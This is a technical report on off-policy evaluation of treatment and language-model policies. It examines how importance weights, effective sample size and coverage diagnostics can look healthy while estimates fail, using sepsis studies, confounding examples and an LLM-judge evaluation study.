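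Some methods reduce the problem by multiplying each reward only by the ratios up to that point. This helps when rewards arrive along the way, because early rewards are multiplied by fewer ratios, but it doesn't help when the only reward is survival at the end.

### States that the log does not contain

A check at logged states can pass even though the policy soon reaches states outside the log. Suppose 1,000 patients receive one drug in the morning and one in the evening, and the recorded state is their blood pressure, which is the same for everyone. Half get drug X both times and half get drug Y both times. The target policy gives X in the morning and Y in the evening. The check passes because 500 patients got the policy's drug at each time, but no patient got X followed by Y.

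Each of these decisions has 500 matches and a logging probability of 0.5, so it passes any reasonable count or ratio check. But nobody in the log received X followed by Y. If Y is dangerous for someone who still has X in their blood, we couldn't learn that from the log.

Trajectory weights reveal this gap. Every patient's treatment differs from the policy's choice at one of the two decisions, so all 1,000 weights are zero. Adding the previous drug to the state also reveals it, because none of the 500 patients who had X in the morning received Y in the evening.

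Even with a complete description of the state, a policy can reach states that are rare in the data. Suppose all patients start at the same dose level, clinicians raise or lower it by one step with equal probability at each of 11 decisions, and only the current level affects what happens next. One target policy always raises the dose. Another raises it from the starting level and lowers it from one step above. Every action of both policies has a logging probability of 0.5 in every state, so checking the actions alone cannot distinguish the policies. Yet by the last decision, only one logged patient in 1,024 is at the level the first policy would have reached.

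### Occupancy ratios and concentrability

The *state-action occupancy* $d_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the probability that, under policy $\pi$, a patient is in state $s$ and receives action $a$ at decision $h$. The *occupancy ratio* compares this probability under the two policies:

$$\frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\pi_0}(s,a)} = \frac{d_h^{\pi}(s)}{d_h^{\pi_0}(s)} \cdot \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}.$$

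The last factor is the importance ratio for a single decision. The factor before it measures state drift, which is how much more often the new policy brings patients to this state than the logging policy did. A check of only the actions in logged states omits the state-drift factor.

| | Always raise | Stay near the start |
|---|---|---|
| Logging probability of each action | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Logged patients who match all 11 decisions | 1 in 2,048 | 1 in 2,048 |
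| Logged patients at the policy's dose level for the last decision | 1 in 1,024 | About 1 in 4 |
| Largest occupancy ratio | 2,048 | 8.1 |

The second policy shows that a log can contain relevant data even when only a tiny share of its trajectories match the policy. In a log of 1,000 patients, about 123 are at the policy's dose level for the last decision and receive the action it would choose. Most of them reached that level through different earlier actions. A method based on occupancy ratios can use these patients' data, whereas one that weights whole trajectories discards nearly all of it.

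However, occupancy ratios are reliable only if the recorded state is complete. In the two-drug example, the ratio calculated from blood pressure alone is only 2, because patients who had X in the morning look the same as those who had Y.

The *concentrability coefficient* $C_{\pi}$ is the largest occupancy ratio over all decisions, states and actions. It extends the constant $C$ from the start of the report to every step of the sequence. The all-policy version is the largest $C_{\pi}$ that any policy can produce. In the dose example it is 2,048, even if the analyst only wants to evaluate the policy that stays near the start, whose own coefficient is 8.1.

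Even a finite all-policy coefficient is not always enough for learning. Che reviews results for problems in which every policy's value is a linear function of known features. Some of these problems need an impractically large amount of data if the log may consist of isolated transitions, but a reasonable amount is enough if it consists of whole trajectories.

Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates state drift with a ten-by-ten grid. The logging policy chooses every action with equal probability in every state, for 5,000 episodes of up to 30 steps. The learned policy moves toward high-reward areas that random movement seldom reaches, and its ESS falls to 74 at the worst step. Adding 200 episodes from a slightly randomised version of the learned policy raises this to 312. The numbers are probably illustrative, since the survey introduces no new data or code,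 but the example shows why a few episodes from the new policy can help more than many more random ones.

### Estimating the ratio from simulated trajectories

An analyst can calculate the occupancy of both policies in the dose example because its rules are known. In a hospital, the occupancy of the new policy depends on how patients would respond to it. Steier describes an estimate that uses a learned model of those responses, and builds a deployment gate on the result:

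1. Fit a model to the log that predicts the next state from the current state and action.
2. Simulate trajectories in which the target policy chooses the actions and the model supplies the next states.
3. For each decision number, train a classifier to distinguish logged state-action pairs from simulated ones.
4. Convert the classifier's probabilities into ratios, limit the largest ones, and calculate the ESS at each step.

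If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of logged and simulated pairs and estimates a probability $c$ that a pair is simulated, the estimated ratio is $c/(1-c)$. For example, a probability of 0.9 gives a ratio of 9.

The method is circular because the ratio is meant to detect missing data but depends on a model that is least reliable where data are missing. In the two-drug example, the model has no examples of X followed by Y, so it will probably predict the response of patients who took Y all day. The simulated patients will then look like logged ones, and the ratios will wrongly indicate good coverage.

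Steier recommends fitting the models on one part of the log and calculating the ratios on another. This prevents overfitting from making coverage look better than it is, but it doesn't fix the gap in the log, which both parts share. A large estimated ratio is still a useful warning, since it means either that the policy goes outside the logged data or that the model's predictions are strange. A small ratio is weaker evidence of good coverage, especially at late decisions, where the estimate depends on many predicted states in a row.

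### The 2018 sepsis study

Both kinds of shrinkage appeared in early attempts to learn treatment rules for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) used records of 19,275 patients from MIMIC-III, a public intensive-care database. It divided each stay into four-hour intervals with 47 recorded features. Each of the 25 possible actions combined one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The only reward came at the end, with +100 for survival and −100 for death.

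For the main evaluation, they grouped patients' measurements into 750 clusters and treated each cluster as a state. They then split the data at random 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80% of the patients and evaluating it on the rest with five estimators:

| Estimator | Method | Estimates for the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Per-decision importance sampling | Weights each reward by the ratios up to that point | Spread over many orders of magnitude |
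| Doubly robust | Uses weighted outcomes to correct a model's predictions | Spread over many orders of magnitude |
| Weighted per-decision | As the first, but divides by the sum of the weights | More realistic, with a wide spread |
| Weighted doubly robust | As the second, with weights scaled to sum to one | Similar average, smaller spread |
| Model-based | Predicts outcomes from a model fitted to the log | Small spread, far too optimistic |

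The true value must lie between −100 and 100, so the unweighted estimates were useless. The model-based estimates were more consistent but hardly more believable. Later rewards were discounted, so even a value of about 50 implied that no patient would die. The model's estimate of about 70 could be right only if no patient died and stays were also much shorter.

The spread arises because, of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. Gottesman and colleagues call this count the effective sample size, although the usual formula would give a lower number if the non-zero weights were unequal. These patients stayed for an average of 3.7 intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common action matched only 167 patients, with an average stay of 6 intervals.

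The choice of estimator also affected which policy looked best. The weighted doubly robust estimates favoured the learned policy over the clinicians, but this advantage disappeared with the weighted per-decision estimator, under which never giving fluids or vasopressors seemed best. That policy matched only untreated patients, who were at lower risk from the start. The same bias probably inflated Matsson and Johansson's estimate for a no-drug policy.

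The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, which made little clinical sense. Clinicians usually treated such patients aggressively, and many died anyway. Because the data contained almost no records of very sick patients who went untreated, the algorithm could assign a higher value to withholding treatment than to treatments with known poor results. Fujimoto and colleagues found the same extrapolation error in simulated robots.

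How the algorithm groups patients into states can change the policy under test as well as the counts. In a separate test with 100 clusters, Gottesman and colleagues repeated the clustering from four other random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original one on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%.

Instead of using importance weights, some researchers had judged a learned policy by comparing mortality with the gap between its recommended doses and the actual doses. Mortality was lowest where the gap was smallest, but Gottesman and colleagues found almost the same pattern for a random policy and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so a large gap mostly indicated a sicker patient. Gottesman and colleagues advised inspecting the importance weights and evaluating policies that randomise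 and stay close to what clinicians do.

### A language-model policy in 2026

Newer methods still have this problem. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to imitate clinicians' choices among 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors. It then uses best-of-N sampling, in which a separately trained value function selects from eight candidate treatments at each decision, favoring those on which its estimates agree.

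On 500 test patients from MIMIC-III, the policy had an estimated value of 0.881, compared with 0.667 for the clinicians, on a scale from −1 for death to 1 for survival. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.091 to 0.300. But the effective sample size (ESS) for whole trajectories was 1.9, and one patient had about two-thirds of the total weight.

The interval is narrow despite the low ESS partly because the estimate starts from a fitted model's predictions for all 500 patients. Pei and colleagues resampled the patients but kept the fitted models fixed, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty in fitting them. They present the result as a retrospective estimate, not as evidence of lower mortality.

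The evaluation limited each decision's ratio to between 1/20 and 20, and 47% of the ratios fell outside this range. If the model of the clinicians' behaviour is accurate, ratios average one under the logging policy, so at most 5% can exceed 20. In at least 42% of logged decisions, then, the new policy was less than a twentieth as likely as the clinicians to choose the treatment the patient received.

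Extreme ratios at single decisions are not necessary for the ESS to collapse, as three of the policies show:

| Policy | Ratios outside the limits | ESS out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with value-based choice | 47.06% | 1.9 |
| Numerical model that imitates clinicians | 0.19% | 2.46 |
| Random choice among the 25 actions | 0.84% | 1.0 |

The imitation policy had almost no extreme ratios, but small differences from the estimated clinician policy compounded over the stay. Some of these differences may come from a setting that made the imitation model favour its most likely actions. For the random policy, the doubly robust estimate was −1.498, which is lower than the value if every patient had died.

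In a second hospital, with 571 patients, Pei and colleagues mixed each new policy with the estimated clinician policy to keep the ratios within the limits. The estimated advantage of their method was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. This analysis also differed from the first in other ways, including using only five vasopressor levels. Because mixing moves each policy closer to existing practice, the estimate provides less information about the policy originally proposed.

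### Advising only where clinicians' choices vary

A policy that changes fewer decisions can keep much more of the log. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies low blood pressure in intensive care. It identifies 19 *decision regions* in 102,844 hourly records. Each region is a group of similar patients who had received different treatments. The paper's policies choose no treatment, fluids, vasopressors or both in these regions, and follow usual practice elsewhere.

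Three policies, each learned with a different definition of reward, had an ESS between 705 and 785. Current practice had an ESS of 1,000, which suggests that each evaluation used about 1,000 trajectories. According to Zhang and colleagues, other recent attempts with the same data had reached an ESS of a few hundred at most. Limiting advice to decisions where clinicians already disagree improves coverage at each of those decisions, and leaving all other decisions unchanged means fewer ratios are multiplied together.

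Two features of the calculation also raise the ESS. The hypotension study treated consecutive hours in one region as a single decision, which removed some treatment changes within a visit. It also capped the weights at their 95th percentile. In the running example, this cap would reduce policy B's two weights of 100 to 1.43 and raise its ESS from 47 to 562, although the log would still contain only two severe patients on the low dose. The figures of 705 to 785 are therefore not directly comparable with uncapped values from other studies.

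A high ESS did not guarantee sensible advice either. In the two regions with the most severe low blood pressure, two of the three policies recommended no treatment, much like the 2018 sepsis policies, although this time the log contained different treatment choices. Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors may have seen no way to save some of these patients, and they recommend further investigation before anyone uses the policies at the bedside.

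### How the length of a time step changes the result

Most sepsis studies use four-hour steps, but analysts can choose another length. An 80-hour record contains 80 decisions at one-hour steps or ten at eight-hour steps, so the number of ratios in the product depends partly on that choice.

In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours for the same 18,377 intensive-care stays. They learned policies with a method that excludes actions clinicians rarely take, and evaluated them with 10% of the clinicians' estimated probabilities mixed in. The table gives the ESS for policies that used a nearest-neighbour model of the clinicians' behaviour, each tested on data with its own step length.

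| Step length | Most decisions in 80 hours | ESS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80 | 48 |
| 2 hours | 40 | 81 |
| 4 hours | 20 | 162 |
| 8 hours | 10 | 306 |

Sun and Tang attribute the increase to the number of decisions, because shorter steps give a policy more opportunities to depart from what the clinicians did. Policies trained on hourly data also had a higher effective sample size (ESS) when tested on eight-hour data (341) than on hourly data (48).

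The exact figures partly reflect how Sun and Tang chose the policies. They set a minimum ESS by hand for each step length, from 40 for one hour to 275 for eight, and picked the policy with the highest estimated value among those that met it. They also capped the trajectory weights at $1.438^H$, where $H$ is the number of decisions. This cap is about 38 for ten decisions but more than a trillion for 80, so it affects eight-hour data more. But the candidate policies showed the same pattern before selection, with ESS reaching about 80 on hourly data and more than 350 on eight-hour data. Policies that used a neural network to model the clinicians fit the pattern less closely, with an ESS of 160 for hourly steps, 67 for four-hour steps and 431 for eight-hour steps.

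Shorter time steps don't necessarily reduce coverage if treatment rarely changes from hour to hour. A policy with a 91.5% chance of agreeing with the logged treatment each hour would match about as many complete trajectories as one with a 70% chance every four hours. Coverage falls when the extra decisions lead the policy to depart from the logged treatment more often.

Longer time steps raise the ESS without adding patients or treatments to the log. They merge actions over time, much as wider dose bins merge doses. A litre of fluid given in the first hour and a litre spread over eight hours become the same action, even if patients respond differently to them. The high ESS then applies to a policy that specifies only the eight-hour total, so someone who deploys it still has to decide how quickly to give the fluid.

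## Can a diagnostic look healthy when coverage is missing?

Weight diagnostics use only the decisions that appear in the log. If the decisions that matter most to the target policy are absent, the remaining weights can be nearly equal and the effective sample size (ESS) high. Modifying the weights to stabilize an estimate can also raise the ESS while coverage is still missing.

### When the large weights disappear

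Policy B, which gives everyone the low dose, had an ESS of only 47 because two severe patients had weights of 100. The same clinicians had a 13% chance of giving the low dose to none of the 200 severe patients. In that case, every non-zero weight would be 1.43, and the ESS would be 560. The table assumes that the analyst knows the logging probabilities.

| Severe patients on the low dose | Chance | ESS | Mean weight | Largest weight's share |
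|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 560 | 0.8 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 27% | 73 | 0.9 | 11% |
| 2 | 27% | 47 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 4 | 9% | 35 | 1.2 | 8% |

A rule requiring an ESS of at least 100 would accept only one log in the table, the one with no evidence about severe patients on the low dose. The self-normalised estimate from that log would again be about 0.90, well above policy B's true recovery rate of 0.82.

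The mean weight of 0.8 reveals the gap. Its standard error, estimated from the same log, is only about 0.02, so an analyst would be unlikely to attribute the shortfall from one to chance. But self-normalising divides every weight by this mean, which makes the new mean exactly one. Anyone who looks only at the normalised weights will miss the gap.

Mean weights by group are more informative because the expected mean is one in every state, not just overall. Here, the mean for severe patients would be zero. Group means also reveal gaps too small to show in the overall mean.

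### Clipping large weights

Many analysts clip, or cap, large weights, which makes the estimate depend less on a few patients but adds some bias. With a limit of 10, policy B's two weights of 100 fall to 10, and its ESS rises from 47 to 501. The severe patients' share of the total weight falls from 20% to 2.4%, although they still make up 20% of the patients the policy would treat. The self-normalised estimate rises from about 0.82 to about 0.89.

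An ESS of 501 is correct for the clipped weights, but it measures the precision of an estimate that now gives severe patients very little weight. An analyst who clips weights should report the ESS before and after clipping, and compare each group's share of the total weight with its share of the patients.

### How large a log does reweighting need?

Policy B's missing rows are an example of a general problem in *importance sampling*, the statistical name for estimating averages under one distribution from weighted draws from another. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, relate the number of draws needed to the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For policies, this is the average logarithm of the importance ratio over the target policy's decisions:

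$$L = D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_s p(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}.$$

It is zero if the two policies are identical. The required sample is roughly $e^L$, provided that $\log w$ is close to $L$ for most of the target policy's decisions. More precisely, if $n = e^{L+t}$ for some $t \ge 0$, the expected absolute error of the weighted estimate is at most

$$\lVert r \rVert \left( e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{P_\pi(\log w > L + t/2)} \right),$$

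where $\lVert r \rVert$ is the root-mean-square reward under the target policy. If instead $n = e^{L-t}$, then for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1 the mean weight $\bar w$ satisfies

$$P(\bar w \ge 1 - \delta) \le e^{-t/2} + \frac{P_\pi(\log w \le L - t/2)}{1-\delta}.$$

So in a log that is much too small, the mean weight will probably fall well short of one.

The result fits the previous section's calculations for sequences. If clinicians choose the target policy's action 70% of the time at each of 20 decisions, $L$ is $20 \times 0.357 = 7.1$, and it takes $e^L$, or about 1,250, patients to expect one full match. Each further decision adds 0.357 to $L$ and so multiplies the number of patients needed by 1.43.

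Policy B shows why the condition on $\log w$ matters. Its $L$ is 1.21, so $e^L$ is about 3.3, but four patients are too few to evaluate the policy. The log ratio is 0.36 for mild patients and 4.61 for severe ones, and neither is close to the average. With 1,000 decisions, the error bound is slightly above 1, which is useless for a recovery rate. It falls to about 0.17 at around 3,000 decisions, when the log would contain an average of six severe patients on the low dose.

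### Why a small estimated variance is not enough

To decide whether a log is large enough, analysts often estimate the variance of the weighted estimate from the log itself,

$$\hat v_n = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i^2 r_i^2 - \frac{\hat V^2}{n},$$

and accept the estimate if $\hat v_n$ is below some tolerance $\epsilon$. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this check can pass far too early. For any pair of policies that satisfies positivity, and any reward with $\lVert r \rVert \le 1$, there is a sample size no larger than $\epsilon^{-2}\,2^{1+\epsilon^{-3}}$ at which the check passes with probability at least $1 - 4\epsilon$. This limit depends only on the tolerance, whereas the sample needed for an accurate estimate can be arbitrarily large.

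The proof uses the fact that the weights average one, so large weights must be rare. It divides the possible weights into ranges from 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on. With enough ranges, at least one must contain a value $t$ that weights exceed so rarely that a log of $n \approx t/\epsilon^2$ decisions will probably contain no weight above $t$. Every weight in that log is then small compared with $n$, which makes the estimated variance small. Much larger weights may still be possible but missing from the log.

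With a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is about $2 \times 10^{303}$, so the theorem shows that the check can fail in principle but doesn't predict when it will fail on real logs. But Chatterjee and Diaconis also give an example with ordinary sample sizes. It is equivalent to trajectories of 100 choices between two drugs, where the logging policy picks drug X half the time and the target policy picks it 70% of the time.

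Under the target policy, 84% of trajectories contain at least 66 choices of X. Under the logging policy, fewer than one in 1,000 do, so a log of 1,000 trajectories has about a 41% chance of containing no such trajectories. In logs without them, the mean weight averages about 0.16, but its estimated standard error is only about 0.06. An analyst who relied on that standard error would think the estimate was much more accurate than it is. In Chatterjee and Diaconis's simulation, the estimated standard error stayed fairly small from one draw to a million.

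The theorem does not cover self-normalised versions of the variance estimate, so it does not cover ESS. Chatterjee and Diaconis suspect these versions may have the same flaw but have no proof. They also doubt that estimating the KL divergence from the weights would help, because that estimate depends on the same missing rows.

A simpler limit does apply to ESS. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) shows that the KL divergence of normalised weights on $n$ rows from equal weights is at most $\log n$, however different the two policies are. For the chi-squared divergence, which equals $n/\text{ESS} - 1$, the limit is $n - 1$. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the weights in a log of 1,000 rows that evaluating a policy needs a million rows.

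When the weights have infinite variance, Sanz-Alonso suggests replacing the usual ESS with $n/e^{D}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence of the normalised weights from equal weights. For policy B this gives 299 instead of 47, so the replacement is much less sensitive to the two heavily weighted patients. If no severe patient had received the low dose, both versions would equal 560.

### Averaging over possible logs

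The alternative that Chatterjee and Diaconis propose is the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over many possible logs of the same size:

$$q_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\max_i w_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right].$$

They suggest accepting a sample size if $q_n$ is below a threshold such as 0.01. Averaging over logs makes $q_n$ useful for policy B. In the log where no severe patient received the low dose, the largest share is only 0.002. But the average over all the logs the same clinicians could have produced is about 0.085, because most of those logs contain at least one weight of 100.

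Calculating $q_n$ requires new draws of the actions but no new outcomes. If the logging policy is a program with known probabilities, an analyst can redraw an action for every logged state, calculate the weights, and repeat this a few hundred times. This works directly only for single decisions, since in a sequence the new actions would lead to new states. In a hospital, the analyst would have to draw from an estimated model of the clinicians' choices. If that model gives the low dose zero probability for severe patients, the missing rows will never appear in the redrawn data.

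A small $q_n$ is necessary for an accurate estimate but not always sufficient. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a counterexample, equivalent to a target policy that chooses one particular action half the time when the logging policy chooses it once in a million decisions. In nearly every log of 1,000 decisions, all the weights are 0.5. The ESS is 1,000, the largest share is 0.001, and $q_n$ is about 0.002. Of these measures, only the mean weight of 0.5 shows that coverage is missing.

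### A high ESS with near-random rankings

*Causal Judge Evaluation* provides a real example. The study estimated the average quality of five language-model policies' answers to 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts. The logged answers came from Llama 3.3 70B with standard instructions. The other four policies were a clone that differed only in its random seed, the same model with different instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a deliberately misleading assistant.

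GPT-4.1 nano judged every answer, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, provided reference scores. The study used a sample of the reference scores to correct GPT-4.1 nano's scores, and treated each policy's average reference score as its true value.

Every target policy except the clone had a raw effective sample size (ESS) below 1% of the log. To stabilise the weights, the study fitted one rising and one falling curve of weight against judge score, then blended these with a constant weight of one to reduce the variance of the estimate. This raised the ESS above 80% for every policy.

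Even with stabilised weights, the estimates still ranked policies slightly worse than chance. They ordered 47.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by guessing, and picked the best policy 19.0% of the time, compared with 20%. When the study instead generated new answers from each policy and used the corrected judge scores, it ordered 91.8% of pairs correctly, or 94.4% with an adjustment for answer length. These figures are averages over 1,250 runs per method, with varying sample sizes and amounts of reference data.

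Part of the high ESS comes from the stabilisation procedure, which by default limits the variance of the weights to one. With a mean weight of one, this guarantees an ESS of at least half the log size, whatever the log contains.

Nearly equal weights also keep every estimate close to the average logged score. This probably explains why the stabilised estimates had a typical error of only 0.025, almost the same as the 0.022 for new answers (both figures exclude the misleading assistant), but could not rank the policies. If the remaining policies are of similar quality, the logged average is a close estimate for each of them.

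The stabilised estimates could not reliably identify the misleading assistant either, although its reference scores were far lower than the others'. A method that always ranked it last and guessed the order of the others would order 70% of the pairs correctly.

### Deriving the coverage bound

*Causal Judge Evaluation* explains the failure with a lower limit on the standard error, the *coverage-limited efficiency bound*. Take any set $T$ of state-action pairs, and let $\alpha$ be the share of the target policy's decisions that fall in $T$ and $\beta$ the share of the logging policy's decisions that do. The derivation has four steps:

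1. Outcomes vary even when the state and action are the same. If their variance is at least $\sigma^2$ everywhere in $T$, the variance of the weighted outcome $wr$ is at least $\sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[w^2 \mathbf{1}_T]$, where $\mathbf{1}_T$ is 1 for pairs in $T$ and 0 otherwise.
2. If all the weights in $T$ were equal, each would be $\alpha/\beta$, and $\mathbb{E}[w^2 \mathbf{1}_T]$ would be $\beta(\alpha/\beta)^2 = \alpha^2/\beta$.
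3. Unequal weights raise this to $(\alpha^2/\beta)(1+\chi^2)$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' distributions inside $T$.
4. Dividing by $n$ and taking the square root gives

$$\text{SE} \ge \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n} \cdot \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt\beta} \cdot \sqrt{1+\chi^2}.$$

The middle factor is the coverage term and the last is the shape term. For policy B, let $T$ contain only severe patients on the low dose. Then $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.002, so the coverage term is about 4.5. The shape term is 1 because the weights in $T$ are equal. If half of these patients recover, $\sigma$ is 0.5, and the standard error for a log of 1,000 is at least 7 percentage points.

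For text, the study defines $T$ by *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of a token's probability (a token is a word or part of a word). An answer belongs to $T$ if its average surprisal per token, under the target policy, is no higher than the 90th percentile for the target policy's own answers, so $\alpha$ is 0.9. *Target-typicality coverage* (TTC) is the share of logged answers that fall in $T$, and it estimates $\beta$.

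### Does low coverage explain the failure?

The next table shows the reported results and splits the reported increase in standard error into the two terms. The last two columns are calculated with $\alpha = 0.9$, assuming that the reported increase is the product of the two terms.

| Target policy | Raw ESS | Stabilised ESS | TTC | Reported increase | Coverage term | Implied shape term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
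| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% | 1.9× | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Different instructions | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% | 60.5× | 1.3 | 47 |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% | 23.8× | 2.1 | 12 |
| Misleading assistant | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% | 37.6× | 1.8 | 21 |

The coverage term at most doubles the standard error, which about four times as much data would offset. Nearly all of the reported increase comes from the shape term. Among the three policies that differ from the logging policy, the one with the highest TTC also has the largest increase, so TTC alone is a poor guide to how serious the problem is.

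One reason is that TTC averages over tokens, whereas the weights depend on the whole answer. A difference of 0.02 per token in log probability adds up to 6 over 300 tokens, which is a probability ratio of about 400. Two logged answers can therefore both count as typical of the target policy and still have very different weights.

The study's own check for shape mismatch compares the policies' distributions of judge scores. It can also miss the problem, because two policies can write quite different answers and still receive similar scores.

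The reported increases are also hard to reconcile with the raw ESS. For weights that average one, the product of the two terms cannot exceed $\sqrt{n/\text{ESS}}$, which is about 12 to 16 for these three policies, but the reported values run from 24 to 61. Different ways of normalising the weights may explain this discrepancy, but it makes the exact split between the terms uncertain.

Unreliable probabilities also distort the diagnostics. The clone is the same policy that produced the log, so its weights should all be one and its ESS should be 100%. Its raw ESS was 26.2%, and its TTC was 79.6% when it should have been about 90%. The study attributes such errors to causes like inconsistent text processing and small numerical differences between model calls.

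If equally large errors affected the other policies, independently of the true weights, they would reduce the ESS by a factor of about four. Correcting for them would raise those policies' raw ESS only to between 1.5% and 2.7%. On this estimate, most of the loss comes from real differences between the policies, though the errors may well be larger for a different model than for a clone. *Causal Judge Evaluation* notes that its data cannot cleanly separate these errors from real policy differences.

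A simulation with exact probabilities shows that poor coverage alone can make the weighted estimate fail. As the sequences grew from 25 to 400 tokens, TTC fell from above 0.8 to below 0.01 for medium and large differences between the policies, and the error of the weighted estimate rose from about 0.02 to about 0.5. The error of estimates from new sequences stayed at about 0.01 at every length. But TTC was much higher in the experiment with real models, at 0.19 to 0.49, so the simulation doesn't show that poor coverage caused the failure there.

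In the KL result, $e^L$ grows quickly with answer length. With a divergence of 0.03 per token, described as small in the study, $e^L$ is about 20 for a 100-token answer and about 3.3 million for a 500-token answer.

The bound also applies only to the true importance ratios, and stabilised weights differ from them. Stabilisation flattens the weights, which can bring the standard error below the bound but introduces bias. Most likely, real differences and noisy probabilities made the raw weights unusable, and stabilisation then removed most of the information about how the policies differed. The raw weights ranked the policies no better, with 38.3% of pairs in the right order.

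### How never treating critical patients can look best

Missing rows can also make a dangerous policy look better than current practice. Suppose a log contains 700 stable and 300 critical patients. Clinicians treat half of the stable patients. Of those treated, 96% survive, compared with 98% of those left untreated. Clinicians leave a critical patient untreated 0.5% of the time, so there is a 22% chance that the log contains no untreated critical patients. Critical patients survive 60% of the time with treatment and would survive 10% of the time without it.

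A policy that never treats anyone gives non-zero weight only to untreated patients. If every critical patient was treated, these are the 350 untreated stable patients, each with a weight of 2. The ESS is 350, and no patient has more than 0.3% of the weight.

| Quantity | Survival rate |
|---|---|
| Current practice | 85.9% |
| Never treating, true value | 71.6% |
| Never treating, self-normalised estimate | 98.0% |
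| Never treating, model-based estimate | 87.2% |
| Never treating, doubly robust estimate | 87.2% |

The self-normalised estimate is the survival rate of untreated stable patients. The model-based estimate comes from a model in which treatment changes survival by the same amount for everyone. Treated stable patients did slightly worse than untreated ones, so the model predicts that 62% of critical patients would survive without treatment. The model fits the three groups in the log perfectly, but the log contains no untreated critical patients, so it cannot show that this prediction is wrong.

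The doubly robust estimate matches the model-based one because all the weighted outcomes belong to stable patients. The model is right about those patients, so the correction to its predictions is zero. The agreement between the two estimates is therefore no evidence that either is right about critical patients.

The same pattern may have helped the no-treatment policy in the 2018 sepsis study. In the invented log, the overall mean weight of 0.7 shows that coverage is missing, and the mean weight of zero for critical patients shows where.

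## What can go wrong when the logged data does cover the policy?

An estimate can be wrong even if the log contains many decisions like those the target policy would make. Clinicians may have chosen treatments for reasons that also affect survival, or a learning algorithm may need far more data than good coverage suggests, and coverage diagnostics don't measure either problem.

### A harmful drug that looks helpful

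A *confounder* is something that influenced both the logged action and the outcome. Suppose half of 1,000 patients are sick and half are fairly healthy. Clinicians can see which are which, but the log doesn't record it. They give a drug to 80% of the healthy patients and 20% of the sick ones. The drug lowers survival by 5 percentage points in both groups.

| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
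| Healthy | 400 patients, 85% survive | 100 patients, 90% survive |
| Sick | 100 patients, 45% survive | 400 patients, 50% survive |
| Everyone in the log | 500 patients, 77% survive | 500 patients, 58% survive |
| True value of treating everyone or no one | 65% | 70% |

In the log, survival is 19 percentage points higher with the drug because most of the patients who received it were healthy. An analyst who relied on those figures would recommend treating everyone, which would cause five more deaths per hundred patients than treating no one.

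The coverage diagnostics all look good. The recorded state omits severity, so it is the same for all patients, and the logging probability of the drug is 0.5. For the policy that treats everyone, the 500 treated patients each have a weight of 2 and the others have a weight of 0. The mean weight is 1, the effective sample size (ESS) is 500, and no patient has more than 0.2% of the total weight. Positivity would hold even if the state included severity, because clinicians treated some patients at both severity levels.

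A larger log would only make the wrong estimate of 77% more precise. Its standard error is about 1.9 points with 1,000 patients and about 0.2 points with 100,000.

No diagnostic computed from this log could detect the error. The log would look the same at a second hospital where all patients are equally ill, clinicians choose by tossing a coin, and the drug really does raise survival from 58% to 77%. Any calculation from the log would therefore give the same result for both hospitals. To tell them apart, the analyst has to know how the clinicians chose.

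If we assume nothing about how the untreated patients would have done on the drug, we can conclude from the log only that treating everyone would save between 38.5% and 88.5% of patients. For treating no one, the range is 29% to 79%. These ranges contain the true values but overlap too much to rank the two policies.

### Recording more can reduce overlap

If the log recorded severity, the logging probability of the drug would be 0.8 for healthy patients and 0.2 for sick ones. The treated patients' weights would be 1.25 and 5, respectively, and the weighted survival rate would be 65%, the true value. The ESS would fall from 500 to 320, so the correct analysis would have a lower ESS than the misleading one.

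D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) describe a general conflict in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. Recording more *covariates* (features of the patient) usually makes hidden confounding less likely, but it also makes treatment easier to predict, which leaves fewer comparable patients who received something else.

The next table extends the example to clinicians who consider several independent features, each favourable in half of patients. A favourable feature multiplies the odds of treatment by four, and an unfavourable one divides them by four. The log records every feature that clinicians use.

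| Features used and recorded | Lowest probability of treatment | ESS for treating everyone, per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 500 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 320 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 181 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 94 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 23 |

Leaving out four of the five features would make the ESS look much better, but any of those four that affected survival would become a hidden confounder.

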